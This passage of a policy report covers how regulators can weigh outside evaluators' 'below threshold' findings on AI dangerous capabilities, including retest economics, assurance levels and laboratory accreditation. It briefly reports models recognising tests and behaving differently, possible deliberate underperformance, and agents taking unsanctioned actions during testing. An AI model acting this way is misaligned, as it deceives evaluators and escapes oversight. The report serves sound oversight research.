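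The most troubling shared cause is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Their benchmark, *EvalDetectBench*, also measures how recognisable each test is. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning decreased it. The experiments concerned misbehaviour, not ability, but a model that deliberately underperformed whenever it spotted a test could mislead any number of evaluators. Kaur points out that combining their results would then add little, because they would all be observing the same strategy.

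Most real pairs of evaluators probably fall in between. If the second evaluator missed 12 of the 20 dangerous models the first had cleared, the remaining risk would be about 1.5%. An evaluator with a much worse miss rate of 40%, but fully independent misses, would miss only 8 of the 20, leaving a risk of 1%. An authority choosing a second evaluator may therefore do better with a mediocre one that works differently than with an excellent one that uses the same method as the first.

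### When a retest is worth its cost

A retest after a "below threshold" report is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Let p now be the probability that the cleared model is dangerous, and d the chance that the retest would catch a danger the first tester missed. H is the expected loss from leaving that danger undetected, C the cost of the retest, including any delay, f its false-alarm rate and D the cost of a false alarm. The authority should retest if:

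p × d × H > C + (1 − p) × f × D

Suppose the risk is 2.3%, as in the example, and a retest costs $500,000. The retest has a 5% false-alarm rate, and a false alarm costs $10 million in needless precautions. An undetected danger has a 10% chance of leading to a $1 billion loss, so H is $100 million. The right-hand side is then about $1 million. An independent evaluator with a 20% miss rate has a d of 0.8, so the retest would prevent about $1.8 million in expected harm and is worth doing. If the evaluator shares many of the first one's blind spots and d is only 0.4, the retest would prevent about $0.9 million in expected harm, and the authority should spend its money elsewhere.

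The rule assumes that the authority would act on a positive result. If it intends to require strong safeguards anyway, a retest may change nothing. The rule also explains why the Frontier Model Forum singles out surprising, safety-critical and borderline results for repetition, since p or H is likely to be high for these results. When d is zero, a retest is a waste of time even if it costs nothing. But a cheap rerun on an existing test range, with a larger budget or different tools, may be worthwhile even when the remaining risk is small.

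### The AI Assurance Levels

Officials rarely have numbers like these, so a grading scheme may be more practical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an outside audit of an AI developer deserves. The dates and costs are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical work | What it can still miss | When feasible | Rough cost |
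|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months testing one system, with some internal information | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, including staff interviews and reruns of some of the developer's tests | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
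| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous oversight, with full access to the models | Extremely sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification designed to catch deception, by several teams with no shared dependencies | Completely new evasion techniques | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

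Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The dates for the top two levels depend on significant investment starting soon.

AAL-1 audits are weakest at supporting findings of absence, which are the most fragile results to borrow. The sample conclusion for this level, after three weeks of testing, is that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A reader could easily take this as evidence of safety, though an AAL-1 audit cannot detect abilities that appear only under sophisticated elicitation. AAL-2 auditors look for deliberate underperformance and rerun some of the developer's tests, which should make their findings of absence more reliable. AAL-4 requires teams with no shared dependencies, which addresses the risk that evaluators miss the same problems.

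However, the levels describe the auditors' access and effort, and none comes with a miss rate. More access presumably means fewer misses, but an official can't use "AAL-2" as an input to Bayes' rule. Kaur notes that developers often build models known to have a given capability, but almost none report how often their tests bring it out. In Kaur's view, a finding of absence "cannot be weighed at all" without that figure. Barrett and colleagues declined to publish numerical likelihoods for the DeepMind case because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disputes were also about whether the tests measured the right thing, and a precise-looking percentage could easily hide those disputes.

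An official who can't estimate the miss rate can still work backwards to the highest one acceptable for the decision, such as the 8.5% in the 100-to-1 case, and ask the tester for evidence that its rate is no higher. If there isn't any, the official can still use the report to decide what to test next, but shouldn't use it to rule out the danger. Testing evaluators on models with known abilities could provide this evidence, but it may understate an evaluator's miss rate, because the model it assesses next may be better at recognising a test.

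## How accreditation establishes that a laboratory is competent

Few AI evaluators can state their own miss rate, so an official who wants to rely on one needs other evidence that it is competent. In older fields, that evidence usually comes from accreditation. An accreditation body sends experts to examine a laboratory's staff, equipment and records and to watch it work. If the laboratory passes, it receives a certificate for the tests it has shown it can do. A regulator who receives one of its reports can then check that the certificate covers the test instead of investigating the laboratory.

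### What the laboratory has to show

Most testing laboratories seek accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and the IEC. It sets requirements for "competence, impartiality and consistent operation", and according to the IEC (2017) it applies to laboratories of any size.

A laboratory that tests bicycle helmets by dropping them onto an anvil must look for and deal with threats to its impartiality, such as a helmet maker that provides most of its income. Even a manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify. The laboratory must also decide what skills each job needs, train its staff and authorise them for particular tasks.

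If the laboratory uses a published test method, it must verify that it can carry the method out properly before it tests customers' helmets. If it designs its own method or changes a published one, it must validate the method, which means showing that it suits its purpose. It might vary the temperature and the position of the helmet to see how much the result changes. Validation takes more work because nobody else has shown that the method is sound.

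The equipment needs calibration that is traceable, meaning that a documented chain of comparisons connects the shock sensor to a recognised reference. Each comparison in the chain adds some uncertainty, and the laboratory has to estimate the total. Suppose the sensor's calibration contributes an uncertainty of 2%, variation in the drop speed 1%, and ordinary scatter between drops 3%. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is:

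√(2² + 1² + 3²) ≈ 3.7%

Doubling this gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. A measured shock of 285 g (285 times the acceleration due to gravity) is then 285 ± 21 g. If the safety limit is 300 g, the helmet passes on the measured value, but the true shock could be above the limit. A laboratory that reports a "pass" must therefore have a rule that accounts for the uncertainty.

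The laboratory also has to keep checking its own results. It could drop the same rubber pad every morning and plot the readings to catch a drifting sensor early, and it should compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Its reports must identify the item, the method and the result clearly enough for a customer to use them. iTeh Standards' *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*, a summary of the standard, also lists controls for complaints and for work that went wrong. If the laboratory finds that the sensor has been faulty since March, it has to work out which results since then it can no longer rely on.

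### From application to certificate

ISO/IEC 17011 is the standard for accreditation bodies themselves. The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), part of the US standards agency NIST, is one body that follows it. *NIST Handbook 150* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020) describes NVLAP's accreditation procedure.

NVLAP opens a programme for a field of testing when a law or government order calls for one, or when someone requests one and shows a need. It works out the technical requirements with outside experts, often at public workshops. If a programme for helmets existed, the laboratory would apply with an organisation chart, its quality-management documents and the list of tests it wanted to cover. NVLAP would then choose assessors who knew that kind of testing. The laboratory could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest.

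The assessors start by reviewing the laboratory's documents, and if these are poor, the laboratory may have to improve them before anyone visits. The visit usually lasts one to five days, depending on the number of tests. Assessors use a checklist so that they treat each laboratory comparably. They may inspect equipment, read old records, interview staff and watch demonstrations of tests. At the helmet laboratory, an assessor might trace a figure in last year's report to the raw sensor data. Watching a test can reveal problems that documents would not, such as a technician who seats the helmet a little differently on the dummy head each time.

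Most fields also require proficiency testing, in which an organiser compares several laboratories' results on the same or similar items. An unacceptable result counts as a fault, as does skipping a scheduled round.

The laboratory has 30 days to respond to each fault with an analysis of the cause and evidence of a remedy, or a plan if the remedy will take longer. The head of NVLAP, not the assessor, then decides on accreditation. A laboratory can't get its first accreditation until it has resolved every fault.

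NVLAP assesses the laboratory on site again during the first year of accreditation and every two years after that. It can also make extra visits, sometimes unannounced, to investigate a complaint or because it picked the laboratory at random. Two years contain roughly 500 working days, so even a five-day assessment covers about 1% of them. For the rest, NVLAP depends on proficiency tests, complaints and the laboratory's duty to report important changes.

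If a laboratory persistently fails to meet the criteria, NVLAP can suspend its accreditation until the laboratory fixes the problem. It can also revoke all or part of the accreditation. NVLAP publishes these actions with their dates and the tests affected, so a regulator can see whether a report came before or after the laboratory lost its accreditation.

### Why the certificate covers named tests

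NVLAP issues each certificate with a scope of accreditation, which lists the products the laboratory tests, the methods it uses and the tests it performs. For calibration work, the scope also gives the measurement range and uncertainty. NVLAP treats each physical site as a separate laboratory, even when two sites have the same owner and management.

The detail is necessary because competence at one test is a poor guide to competence at another. People skilled at measuring impacts may know little about testing whether a helmet's strap will hold or whether its paint contains lead. Our helmet laboratory could be accredited for the impact test, do the strap test badly and still truthfully call itself accredited. NVLAP therefore allows its symbol only on reports of tests within the scope. An official should check that the method named in the report matches the one in the scope, including the edition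 of the standard.

A laboratory with a fixed scope must ask the accreditor before it adds a method. NVLAP then decides whether the addition requires another visit, a proficiency test or both. This is a nuisance in a field where methods change often.

ISO/IEC 17011 also allows flexible scopes, under which the accreditor confirms that a laboratory is competent to change its methods within stated limits. With a flexible scope for impact tests on protective headgear, the helmet laboratory could start using a new edition of the helmet standard at once or adapt its test to climbing helmets. It would have to validate the change and keep records for the next assessment. The official would have to trust the laboratory's way of validating methods, because the accreditor may not yet have seen the method behind a report. The official would also need the laboratory's current list of methods.

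### The standards for other kinds of body

Accreditation bodies use different standards for organisations that do work other than testing, and the kinds of accreditation are easy to confuse.

| Standard | Who it is for | What they would do with a bicycle helmet |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure the shock to the dummy head |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine helmets from the production line and judge whether they meet the requirements |
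| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certification bodies | Review the evidence and attest that the model meets the safety standard |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Proficiency-testing providers | Send matching helmets to several laboratories and score their results |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assess whether the bodies above are competent |

Inspection often depends more on professional judgement than laboratory testing does, so the inspector's experience matters a great deal. ISO/IEC 17020 classifies inspection bodies by how independent they are. A certification body can leave the testing to a laboratory, but it has to know enough to judge the laboratory's report.

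A proficiency-testing provider must send out nearly identical helmets, or it will blame laboratories for differences between the helmets. *Accreditation Criteria for Proficiency Testing Providers* (2023), from the US accreditation body IAS, therefore requires test items to be sufficiently uniform and stable. The provider must also be competent to establish the value it treats as correct.

An organisation can hold more than one of these accreditations, but each needs its own assessment. A company with an ISO/IEC 17025 certificate for helmet tests has not shown that it can certify helmets.

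### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies may have a reason to be lenient, since many, including NVLAP, depend on fees from the laboratories they assess. The main safeguard is peer evaluation, in which staff from other accreditation bodies examine the accreditor. In the Asia-Pacific region, evaluators studied the accreditor's documents and procedures, then watched its staff assess laboratories or other facilities. They repeated the evaluation every four years (ANSI, 2012).

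An accreditor that passes can sign an international arrangement under which members recognise one another's accreditations as equivalent. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran one for certification bodies. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has since replaced both organisations, as its *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) explains. It took over both arrangements on 1 January 2026. It has been known as Global ACI since April and is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand (Global ACI, 2026). Its first members included 156 accreditation bodies, according to the Spanish accreditor ENAC.

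Existing accreditations carried over without a break. ILAC and IAF no longer operate, but they still formally exist to protect their marks. Laboratories may be able to use those marks until January 2029 or later, so officials will see ILAC's name on valid reports for some time.

Global ACI suggests wording that regulators can use to require results from bodies accredited by a signatory to the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". The standard and scope matter because an accreditor may have signed for some activities and not others. According to a document published by the OECD, 81 accreditors belonged to ILAC's arrangement for inspection in August 2021, but only 37 belonged to the one for proficiency-testing providers.

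Accreditation bodies sign the arrangement but governments do not, so a regulator can still refuse an accredited report unless its own law or a treaty requires it to accept one. UKAS, the UK's national accreditor, is therefore somewhat optimistic when it sums up the idea as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". The evaluators are also colleagues from bodies that will face evaluation themselves. They have good reason to deal with a careless member, because its mistakes could discredit everyone's certificates, but concern for reputation could also make them reluctant to do so publicly.

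### How the FDA adds its own conditions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses accreditation when it reviews medical devices, but does not consider it enough. Manufacturers often have to send the FDA evidence, including laboratory tests, before they can sell a new device. Reviewers used to spend a lot of time asking how laboratories had done certain tests. The agency's voluntary Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) is meant to reduce those questions. It covers tests of whether a device's materials are harmful to the body, and about 97 standards for the safety and essential performance of electrical equipment.

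A laboratory first needs accreditation from an FDA-recognised body, which assesses it against ISO/IEC 17025 and the FDA's own specifications for each test. The laboratory then applies to the FDA, which decides separately. FDA's *Testing Laboratories* sets out the continuing duties. Laboratories should report within five days any change that may affect their participation, attend training and regular calls, and submit a yearly account of complaints. They must also accept audits. Foreign laboratories and manufacturers' in-house laboratories can join.

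In return, the FDA does not intend to ask for more information about the testing methods when a manufacturer submits a summary report from an ASCA laboratory and declares that the device meets the standard. According to the FDA's draft guidance *The Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Program* (2024), the law behind the scheme requires the FDA to accept such results as showing conformity with the standard unless it finds that it should not. In effect, the FDA accepts the results by default and does spot checks. This applies only to conformity with the standard, so the FDA still makes its own decision about the device.

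The FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025* records 136 manufacturer submissions with ASCA reports in 2025, up from 82 in 2024. The FDA asked for a complete test report only once, and seven submissions had deficiencies. These figures probably overstate the work saved so far, because the agency paired its reviewers with an ASCA expert on each submission to train them and also trained 17 new assessors and managers for the accreditation bodies.

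The FDA audits laboratories at three levels. It can ask for the accreditor's latest assessment report, send an observer to the accreditor's next visit, or carry out an audit itself. By the end of 2025 the ASCA scheme had 102 laboratories, and the annual report records four laboratory audits. After two of these the FDA withdrew the laboratory's ASCA status, and the other two audits were still open. The FDA's *Withdrawn ASCA Testing Laboratories* lists four laboratories removed between January 2024 and January 2026, all of them in China. In some cases the FDA had concerns about the integrity of data manufacturers had submitted.

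Two removals in four audits is an alarming rate, though the rate is likely to be lower among the other laboratories because the FDA chooses its audits by risk. The removals still count against treating accreditation as sufficient, since every laboratory in the scheme had passed an accreditor's assessment to get in. A scheduled visit can show that a laboratory is able to do a test properly, but it is much weaker evidence that the laboratory did so on other days.

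Even under the FDA's extra conditions, an ASCA laboratory may subcontract work on electrical safety tests to a laboratory outside the scheme. An official who relies on a report under rules like these needs to know which laboratory did the test.

### Whether accreditation makes laboratories more accurate

The best place to look for an effect of accreditation is proficiency testing, where accredited and non-accredited laboratories measure the same material. In *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test*, Thompson, Mathieson and colleagues (2009) used results from FAPAS, a scheme in which participants state whether their method is accredited. They randomly selected 50 combinations of a substance and a test material from the scheme's 2006 reports, excluded outliers, and compared the two groups' typical values and the spread of their results.

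Accreditation made no detectable difference among the remaining results. A few of the 50 comparisons were statistically significant, but no more than chance could explain, since at the usual 5% level about one test in 20 looks significant even when there is no real difference. The outliers, however, were about twice as common among the non-accredited results.

This pattern makes sense if accreditation mostly prevents blunders. A second person who checks the calculations will catch a misplaced decimal point but won't make a good instrument more precise. Avoiding blunders may well matter more to a regulator than added precision, because a wildly wrong result is more likely to reverse a decision than a slightly imprecise one.

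However, the study can't show that accreditation caused the difference. Careful laboratories may be more likely to seek accreditation. The non-accredited participants were also taking part in a proficiency scheme, so they were perhaps better than non-accredited laboratories in general. And laboratories in such schemes normally know they are being tested, which could hide carelessness in both groups.

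Accreditation is often criticized for checking procedure more than truth. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a review for the UK communications regulator, concluded that third-party schemes focus more on compliance with rules than on improving performance, and that they are slower to adapt in fast-changing fields. This evidence is fairly thin because the review took seven weeks, relied on desk research into 11 schemes, and used "accreditation" loosely enough to include certificates for buildings and companies.

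The criticism is still partly right, because a laboratory can follow a published method perfectly when the method measures the wrong thing. If a helmet standard ignored the twisting forces that injure the brain, every accredited laboratory would miss them, and its certificate would still be valid. The people who write the standard and the regulators who adopt it are responsible for whether it covers the right dangers.

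The criticism is less fair to proficiency testing. NVLAP faults a laboratory that gets an unacceptable result on an item whose properties are already well known, however good its paperwork. *Accreditation Programme*, from New Zealand's national accreditor IANZ, describes such tests as a complement to on-site review by experts. But the tests depend on someone having a suitable item and a trustworthy value for it. Without these, an assessor can judge whether the laboratory's method is reasonable and whether its staff followed it, but can't check whether its result is correct.

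## Whether dangerous-capability testing can be accredited

An evaluator that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities may find nobody to accredit it, however good its work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. Much of what the helmet laboratory had to show would still make sense to require of such an evaluator. How well each requirement fits depends on what it covers and on whether the test concerns cyber-attacks, biological weapons or autonomy, meaning how much an AI agent can do without human help.

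### Requirements that largely carry over

The rules on reporting need the least change. An AI evaluator can identify the item, the method and the result as a laboratory does, as long as it gives the model version, the state of the safeguards and the elicitation details. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state what they left out and why, and to explain enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to list what the evaluator could not assess because it lacked information. Without such a list, a developer could withhold access and still get a clean report. An evaluator testing biological capabilities might have to keep its questions out of the public version, but it could still show them to the relying authority.

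ISO/IEC 17025's approach to staff qualifications partly suits dangerous-capability testing. The standard lets a laboratory decide what skills each job needs, so a cyber evaluator can ask for experience of breaking into networks and a biological evaluator can ask for virologists. But no degree or exam covers elicitation, the skill that most affects whether a test finds anything. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work in or know the field of AI assurance, a broad term for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. The interviewees agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. An accreditor would also need assessors who can recognise poor elicitation, and would have to recruit them from a small pool of people, many of whom work for frontier developers or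 for the evaluators those developers hire.

Accreditors already know how to assess security when the hazard is information. A cyber evaluator may hold working attacks on unpatched software, and a biological evaluator's answer key may itself be dangerous. Locked rooms, vetted staff and access logs can protect both, and an assessor can inspect these measures. Unlike a helmet, however, an AI agent can act on its own during a test. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action during capability testing. An accreditor would therefore have to see that an evaluator's containment works in practice, perhaps by planting a harmless program that tries to get out of the test network and timing how long the staff take to notice.

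### Requirements that need adapting

A stable test item should be easy to provide if evaluators receive copies of the model's weights, which vary less than helmets do. But outside evaluators often reach the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can change the model, its filters or the software around it. In that case, the developer would have to freeze one version for the whole test and confirm that it had done so.

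The tasks also have to stay stable, and they lose much of their value once the answers get into a model's training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers promise not to store or train on evaluators' questions, and that evaluators plant marker text in their question sets to detect a breach later. NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Autonomy tests are harder to keep stable when the agent uses the live internet, because websites change between runs. Saved copies of the sites would fix this but make the tests somewhat less realistic.

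An evaluator can state part of the uncertainty in its result. Suppose a model fails to break into a network in all ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 26% would also fail ten times in a row about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten failures don't rule out a model that is quite good at break-ins. More runs would narrow the range. But this calculation covers only the variation between runs with one set-up. It doesn't cover the error from using weaker prompts or a smaller computing budget than the model needed to succeed, which nearly always makes the model look weaker than it is. A helmet laboratory would have the same problem if it knew how much its results varied between drops but not how inaccurate its sensor was.

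A biological question set has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. With 1,000 questions, the score has little random variation and looks precise, but the main doubt is whether a high score means the model could help someone make a weapon.

That doubt is about whether the method is valid. An AI evaluator that uses a published method could verify today that it runs the method properly by testing an older model and comparing the score with the published one. Validating a method that the evaluator developed itself is harder.

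Cyber methods are the easiest to validate, because the model either ran its code on the target or it didn't. The evaluator can have human experts attack the test network to prove that a way in exists, and feed the scoring software fake successes to see whether it rejects them. The evaluator still has to judge whether the network resembles a real bank's. For autonomy, the evaluator could check whether success on its test tasks predicts success on real projects.

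Evaluators can't test a biological risk by running the real event, and nuclear engineers face a similar restriction. Kalkar and colleagues point to US guidance on computer models of reactor accidents, which engineers validate partly by comparing their predictions with experimental data. A biological evaluator might likewise check whether an AI model's score on laboratory questions predicts how much it helps novices with a harmless procedure. This would take months, and experts would still have to judge whether the result applies to a dangerous procedure.

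Methods also change much faster than accreditors are used to. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. An accreditor that visited every two years, as NVLAP normally does, would miss about a dozen releases from each developer between visits. An evaluator accredited for a fixed scope would need permission whenever it changed its method, which might be every month.

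A flexible scope of accreditation would suit dangerous-capability testing better than a fixed one. It might cover simulated attacks on closed networks and let the evaluator change the prompts, tools and targets without seeking new approval. For each change, the evaluator would rerun an older model and keep a record showing that the new set-up drew out at least as much capability as the old one. The scope would still need firm limits. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving evaluators for defined categories of work, so that a body approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not test cyber capabilities under the same approval.

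### No reference standard for capability

AI evaluators have nothing like the recognised reference behind the helmet laboratory's shock sensor, because capability has no agreed unit.

Autonomy comes closest because evaluators can express a result as the length of task an agent completes, measured by how long the task takes a person, although people work at very different speeds. In biology, OpenAI's provisional threshold for the virus-shell task is a precise number, but the number alone doesn't show how much danger begins at that level. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cyber-attacks in words, so two competent laboratories could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

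Reference models, whose abilities are already known, could fill part of this gap by showing whether an evaluator finds the abilities it should. How much ability is too much would still be a policy decision, which more careful measurement cannot settle.

For now, an accreditor could reasonably attest that an evaluator is competent to run a named cyber test at a stated budget, keep the results secure and report them in full, but not that it is competent to judge whether a model is dangerous.

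### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some companies already advertise an accredited AI certificate, usually for ISO/IEC 42001. This standard covers an organisation's AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to handle AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company assesses risks regularly and whether somebody is responsible for acting on them. The auditor doesn't test any models or check whether anyone at the company is able to test them.

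Accreditation applies to the body that issues a certificate, not to the company that holds it. UKAS assesses certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for those that certify management systems, and they in turn certify companies. In September 2025, seven certification bodies, including BSI and LRQA, were close to completing the first round of UKAS's 42001 project, and 12 more had applications under way. UKAS was watching them audit companies in the UK, the US, China and India. It had also formed a technical committee to define good practice and contracted AI specialists. IAF reports that UKAS and the TIC Council formed a consortium on quality infrastructure for AI. The 42001 project covers certifiers of management systems, not laboratories that test models.

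ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) finds that the standard covers auditors' impartiality but not the quality of their evidence or whether they rely on the same underlying AI as the company they audit. An auditor that used a company's own model to look for that model's faults could miss the same things the model misses.

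The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) suggests that accredited management-system certification may be the most feasible way to raise quality among AI assurance firms in the near term. Such certification could well make their service more consistent, but an evaluator can also make the same mistake consistently, such as stopping every run too early. An official who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should therefore still ask for evidence that the evaluator can do the test.

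### Who would do the accrediting

Brundage and colleagues propose both an accreditation programme and a body to oversee auditors. Individuals would earn a basic credential in AI, audit methods and ethics, then add endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations would qualify based on their credentialed staff and quality management. The oversight body, an "auditor of auditors", would be a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards subject to government approval, and it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, which would make its approvals easier for a foreign authority to accept.

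The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so that developers could not choose their own auditors. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which makes it more important that those agencies oversee private auditors well.

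Much of the US debate concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, has promoted the idea. Its *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field of evaluators as growing but still young. California has now written IVOs into law, though developers do not have to hire one. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and the procedures for suspending an IVO. Applicants for IVO status must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

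Kalkar and colleagues would separate the jobs more strictly. One body would approve IVOs and review their work, while a separately governed administrator would choose the IVOs and pay them from a fund that companies had to support. They also say the approving body should not carry out evaluations itself, because that would give it a conflict of interest. Two other proposals would break that rule. A June 2026 draft of a federal bill would have the US centre, then called CAISI, license IVOs, although the centre also evaluates models. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) proposes that the EU AI Office accredit evaluators, but the Office can now test models too.

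The UK government has chosen to start with individual professionals rather than laboratories. It considered accrediting firms and certifying their processes, but judged the market too immature for either to deliver its full benefits. Under its roadmap, a consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support a professional certificate.

Singapore is introducing accreditation for companies that test generative AI applications, through the government-backed AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that a minister announced the programme in May, with a launch due by the third quarter. The foundation uses published guidelines to check the specific tests a firm claims to do, and warns that accreditation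 does not guarantee that a tested system is safe.

| Proposal or scheme | Who decides | Who pays | What the evaluator must show | How it loses approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | A non-profit with government-approved standards | Several sources for the oversight body; payment of auditors still open | Credentialed staff, quality management, specialist knowledge | The oversight body revokes the credential, and may also fine the auditor |
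| Federation of American Scientists | A federal clearinghouse | Developers, through an opt-in fee | Minimum benchmarks and standards | Presumably by decision of the clearinghouse, which would oversee auditors |
| California's SB 813 | A state agency | The company under assessment, at market rates that cannot depend on the result | Expertise in assessing risk, technical staff, independence | Suspension or termination, for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest or security lapses |
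| Kalkar and colleagues | A designation body that does no testing | Companies, through a compulsory fund | Expertise and quality management now, validated methods later | Serious or repeated faults stop new work and trigger a review |
| Soder and Oueslati | The EU AI Office | Public grants to build the market; developers, by implication, for assessments | Competence, independence and integrity | Under the AI Office's "active oversight", with no grounds set |
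| UK government | A consortium first, perhaps a professional body later | An £11 million public fund for new assurance methods | Individual skills and ethical conduct | No licence exists yet |
| AI Verify Foundation | The foundation | No fees for applicants | Competence at named tests, sound finances, capacity | Approval lapses after 12 months without renewal |

Dubai's scheme, which is sometimes listed with these, concerns data protection and does not test whether a model could help build a weapon. It belongs to the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own data protection law, and covers AI systems that process personal data (Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC*, 2026). Systems in high-risk uses need a certificate from a body that the centre has approved (Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*). GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, an AI-generated summary,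 lists independence, subject expertise and a complaints procedure among the conditions for those bodies.

An amendment that the Dubai centre put out for consultation in 2026 may be the most useful part of its scheme for other authorities. It would let the data protection commissioner recognise outside accreditation and certification schemes. According to Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* (2026), a system with a robust certificate from elsewhere could then avoid a second full certification.

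None of these bodies has everything it needs at the start. A national accreditor such as UKAS knows how to assess laboratories but has to borrow AI experts. A government AI institute has those experts but also tests models itself, sometimes in competition with the evaluators it would be judging. The FDA's arrangement for medical devices suggests that the two could divide the work, with the accreditor assessing the evaluator and the institute writing the specifications for each test and auditing a sample of the results.

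### Whether to start now

New laws are creating demand for AI auditors before anyone has settled what makes an auditor competent. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California has passed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Auditors must register by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If no accreditation exists by then, each developer will have to choose auditors using its own idea of competence.

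Soder and Oueslati make a stronger version of this argument. They wanted the EU to require outside assessments by default, with an exemption if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They argued that a firm demand for assessments would bring new evaluators into the market. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption but no accreditation scheme to show which assessors are qualified.

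Early accreditation might also protect buyers from weak testers. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and described the quality of their services as unclear. It found that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance had been issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation. This is only modest evidence about dangerous-capability testing, because the market also includes bias audits, governance advice and software tools.

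The main reason to wait is that accreditation could lock in poor methods. The UK roadmap warns that certifying an assurance process may imply a consensus that does not exist, and that firms may then find it harder to update their methods. For example, an accredited evaluator might keep testing with last year's amount of computing power because an assessor had approved it. Brundage and colleagues reply that standards should set lasting goals and let practices change. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what an assessor can already check, such as expertise and quality management, and require validated methods once they exist. Both proposals are sensible, but under either one an early certificate would be little evidence that an evaluator's "below threshold" report is right, which is what a relying authority most needs help judging.

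Evaluators may also learn to satisfy the assessor instead of finding dangers. Some practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues felt that standards often constrain assurance work and its results, and the interviews as a whole suggested that certification would be no "silver bullet". The best remedy is to inspect the work itself. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the approving body examine some evaluations at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An inspector who reviews complete run logs is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but these reviews need the same scarce experts as the evaluations.

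The cost of accreditation could drive out small evaluators, who may have the most unusual methods and so be the most likely to catch what others miss. The UK roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. In that survey, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense. Singapore addresses the problem by charging no fees. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small firm submit detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of having a compliance department. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work on an accredited team.

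These measures reduce the cost of getting accredited, but the testing itself can cost far more. METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided the credits free. Without such a gift, a small evaluator could be accredited and still be unable to afford enough runs for a convincing negative result.

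## Judging whether the evaluator is independent enough

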